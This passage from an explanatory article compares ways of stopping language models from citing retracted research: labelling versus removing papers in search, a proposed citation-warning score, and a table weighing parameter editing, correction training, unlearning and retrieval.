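Removing retracted papers from search results is simpler than labelling them, but it can leave the model unable to tell users that a paper was retracted. Labenbacher and colleagues separately tested OpenEvidence, a search tool for health professionals, on the retracted medical papers in their sample. It did well at keeping them out of topic overviews but poorly at identifying them as retracted when asked. Removing the papers without labelling them would produce this pattern, although the study doesn't establish that OpenEvidence works that way. A label would help a model both leave retracted papers out of overviews and identify them when asked.

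Developers would also need to measure whether the check works. Chauhan proposes the score

$$R_a = 1 - \frac{\text{retracted papers cited as support without a warning}}{\max(1,\ \text{all citations used as support})}.$$

An answer with eight supporting citations, two of them to retracted papers without a warning, would score 0.75, while an answer that repeats the stroke finding from memory and cites nothing would score a perfect 1. The check has the same gap because it covers only papers that the search returns and can identify. To cover the rest, a tool would have to pick out the claims in its draft answer and search for the studies behind them, which takes more time and can itself fail.

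### How the repairs compare

| Repair | Largest test described here | Main cost | How well it lasts | What the developer needs beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Editing parameters | Thousands of edits, often with severe damage | Little computing per edit, plus tests for damage | Poorly under many edits or different question forms | The exact claim and a replacement answer |
| Training on corrections | About 500,000 short updates | Training runs, and many documents for each complex claim | Well with varied documents or averaged updates | A correction that the evidence supports |
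| Unlearning | Ten of 200 fictitious authors | A short training run | Forgotten facts can return after harmless training | The text to forget and the abilities to preserve |
| Retrieval | About 500,000 stored answers | Extra time for every answer | As long as the search is on and finds the correction | An up-to-date collection of corrections or retracted papers |

The tests differ too much to rank the correction methods exactly, and most used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. But for tens of thousands of retracted papers, a database check combined with retrieval looks like the most practical method. The developer needs only a list of the papers, doesn't have to work out what is true about each finding, and can reverse a mistaken entry the same day.

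Retrieval doesn't help someone who runs a downloaded open-weight model without a search tool, or someone who wants a false statement erased from the model itself. For a small number of dangerous claims, it may therefore be worth also training on well-supported corrections and testing each new version of the model with search switched off.
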